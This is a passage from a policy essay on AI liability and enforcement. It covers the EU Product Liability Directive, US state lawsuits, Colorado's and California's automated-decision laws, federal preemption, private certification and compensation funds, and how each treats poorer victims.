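The new Product Liability Directive, unlike the AI Act, entitles victims to compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive also ends countries' option to limit a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical defective items.

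These changes should raise the recovery rate, but the directive does little to equalize awards. It requires compensation for financial losses that result from an injury but lets each country decide how to calculate them. National law also determines whether victims can recover for pain and grief, and how much. French and Italian courts can therefore continue to value lost earnings differently. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so someone who lost only welfare payments because of a faulty program could not use it. The Commission proposed another directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

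### American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so much of the enforcement falls to the states. A state attorney general can sue a company under consumer-protection law even if no victim has found a lawyer. Nine states are suing OpenAI. In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that it had not tested its AI lending model for unfair results for Black and Hispanic applicants.

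Discrimination law can also apply to developers. SafeRent, whose software scores rental applicants, agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores were unfair to Black and Hispanic tenants with housing vouchers. A federal court in California has let job applicants over 40 pursue a collective case alleging that Workday's hiring software screened them out. But federal law does not generally prohibit discrimination against people for being poor. The SafeRent plaintiffs relied partly on a Massachusetts law that protects people who receive housing assistance.

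Many such cases depend on disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more without a good reason, even if nobody intended it. This suits the problem well, since a developer can neglect a group just by comparing costs, without meaning to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Victims and states can still bring them where the law allows, but victims who cannot find a lawyer now have less chance of federal help.

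### Colorado's two AI laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the law drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments, and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

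The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires companies to give people information. Companies must tell people when a program materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain what the program did and how to find out who developed it. The person can ask for a human review, but the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Notices must be accessible to people with disabilities or limited English.

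The law's notice requirement could help victims who would otherwise never learn that a program was involved. But the law gives them no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review rules, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation. Victims can still bring existing discrimination claims. In those cases, developers and deployers share liability according to their fault, and a developer generally cannot use a contract to make its customer pay for the developer's own mistakes.

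The exemptions are also wide. The notice and review rules mostly do not apply to hospitals and health insurers, so a program like nH Predict would probably be exempt. The law also excludes some technology for preventing fraud, and the vendors of a system like MiDAS could try to rely on that exclusion.

A separate Colorado law on chatbots also takes effect in January. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, companies will have to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for users who may harm themselves. They will also have to disclose that a chatbot is not human, which could protect someone like Thongbue Wongbandue.

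California's own rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover only systems that make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and only businesses above thresholds such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado's law has no such size limit. California often lets people opt out or appeal to a human, but its rules do not cover insurance or public benefits, which matter greatly to old and poor people.

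### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI, and to stop states from penalizing developers when other people use their models illegally.

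In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" national safety rules.

The RISE Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. A patient injured by a diagnostic program might then be able to sue only the doctor or hospital, and California's malpractice cap protects both.

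### Whether agencies protect everyone equally

Regulators can act even if no victim sues, and American agencies usually value every life equally when they write safety rules. But agencies cannot inspect everyone, and many rely on complaints to decide where to look. If poor people complain less, public enforcement can reproduce the inequality of private lawsuits.

David Weil and Amanda Pyles studied complaints about American employers in 2005. They estimated that for every complaint about overtime, employers had illegally denied overtime pay to about 130 workers, and that the industries with the most violations were often not those with the most complaints. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared complaints with records of known victims in several consumer-protection cases. He found that victims in areas with large minority populations were less likely to complain.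 An agency that relied on complaints alone would have underestimated the harm there.

Evidence on penalties is more mixed. In 1992 the *National Law Journal* reported that federal fines for hazardous-waste violations averaged about $336,000 in the areas with the highest share of white residents and $55,000 in those with the lowest. Mark Atlas reexamined federal penalties in 2001, controlling for differences between cases, and did not find that penalties were lower in minority areas. David Konisky's 2009 study of state enforcement of pollution laws found fewer enforcement actions in poorer counties but no consistent disadvantage for minority counties. The evidence therefore seems stronger for unequal enforcement by income than for unequal fines by race, although none of these studies concerns AI.

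AI regulators may have to be especially selective. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general $46,190 to implement the new law in its first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The office can use other staff, but it could hardly test many systems on that budget. It has also announced that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust (quoted in Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the draft). If a developer never checks how its product works for people in group B, that failure may seem neither egregious nor intentional.

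Agencies can reduce this bias by inspecting some companies at random, or by testing programs on fictional applicants who differ only in age, disability or income. They can also publicly report who their cases protect. From 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report how many cases the office brings against developers and deployers, but the law does not require the office to report who was harmed.

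Government can also be the wrongdoer. A Michigan state agency ran MiDAS, and the state's attorney general announced the settlement on the state's behalf. A law that only an attorney general can enforce gives welfare claimants little protection if the same office defends the agency that accused them.

### Delay and industry influence

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that lawsuits can adapt to new technology more easily than rules can, because a court can judge each accident on its facts while a regulator has to foresee the danger. They also think industry would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. But courts are often slow too, as the patients suing UnitedHealth have found.

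Colorado and the EU both show that a rule can change greatly before it protects anyone. Colorado first postponed its duty of care from February to June 2026 and then abolished it. Crenshaw now asks for at least another 12 months after the final rules appear, a grace period or a staged start, arguing that companies cannot prepare for rules the state will finish only shortly before they apply. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organizations have asked for stronger rules. People who might be wrongly refused a loan or a home seldom have the time or money to comment on draft regulations, so they depend on groups like these.

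Industry criticism is not always a sign of capture. Some requirements may cost more than they are worth, and a company that withdraws a useful service can hurt the people a rule was meant to protect. But delaying a rule hurts people in B more than people in A, because people in B mostly cannot threaten to sue while they wait.

### Private oversight in exchange for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join and met a higher standard of care would be protected from tort suits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while several private bodies could try different methods under government supervision.

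The exchange could benefit people who rarely sue. Suppose the $20 million of harm in each group came from misuse, such as scammers using a model to steal people's savings. With the figures from the opening example, legal protection would remove $8 million of the developer's expected liability to group A but only $0.6 million of its expected liability to group B. If the private body made the developer spend $4 million on each group to prevent the scams, B would gain a great deal and lose very little. A would lose the threat of liability, which already gave the developer enough reason to spend the $4 million.

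All this depends on the private body checking how well people in B are protected. If developers pay that body and can choose a competitor, it has a reason to be lenient, although Ball includes safeguards against this. Victims would also lose their claim against the developer, who is often the only defendant able to pay. But the protection Ball proposes would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer law, so a developer could still be liable for discriminatory software. A patient injured by ordinary use of a faulty medical adviser could still sue too.

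In September 2026, California passed one law setting criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because they would create separate Californian standards while national and international ones were still developing. Auditors could find errors that no victim would notice, but a law would have to require them to look for differences between groups.

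### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims who have no realistic chance in court. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes funds at least partly financed by the AI industry, modeled on the guarantee schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails. The funds would cover harm that nobody could have foreseen, for which courts often deny compensation, as well as claims too expensive or complex to pursue. Many claims by people in group B would qualify because they are too expensive or complex to pursue.

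Whether a fund also prevents injuries depends on who pays into it. Suppose a fund pays $20 million to the ten people injured in B and divides the cost equally among ten developers. The company responsible contributes only $2 million, so it still saves money by not fixing the flaw, which would cost $4 million. If the fund charged that company the full $20 million, the company would fix the flaw. But the fund would then need to establish which company caused each injury, which brings back some of the expense of a lawsuit.

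Even when claiming is easy, some groups of injured people may be less likely to claim than others. New Zealand compensates people for accidental injuries without requiring them to prove fault, but a 2006 study by Marie Bismark and colleagues found that, among patients with medical injuries there, older patients and those from the poorest areas were less likely to claim. The September 11 fund reached nearly everyone eligible, but it dealt with one famous event and a known list of victims. An AI fund would have to look for victims instead of waiting for applications. It could ask developers to report injuries, or pay everyone affected by an error that a regulator had found.

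A fund would still pay high earners more if it replaced lost wages, as New Zealand's partly does, instead of paying a standard amount for each type of injury.

### Using rules and lawsuits together

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but recommend both. Regulators can require precautions against harm that victims cannot trace or that companies could never pay for. Lawsuits can encourage companies to do more than the rules require, and can expose dangers that regulators missed. Legislators sometimes offer companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for obeying the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues urge caution about this because a rule may be outdated or too weak.

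Safety rules can also help people sue when lawyers would otherwise turn them away. Courts often treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so a victim may not need to pay experts to prove carelessness from scratch. The lawyers in Shepherd's survey would accept much smaller cases if they were almost certain to win. If a regulator's findings made a win that likely, the cleaner and the retired person in the earlier example would have a good chance of finding a lawyer even with capped awards.
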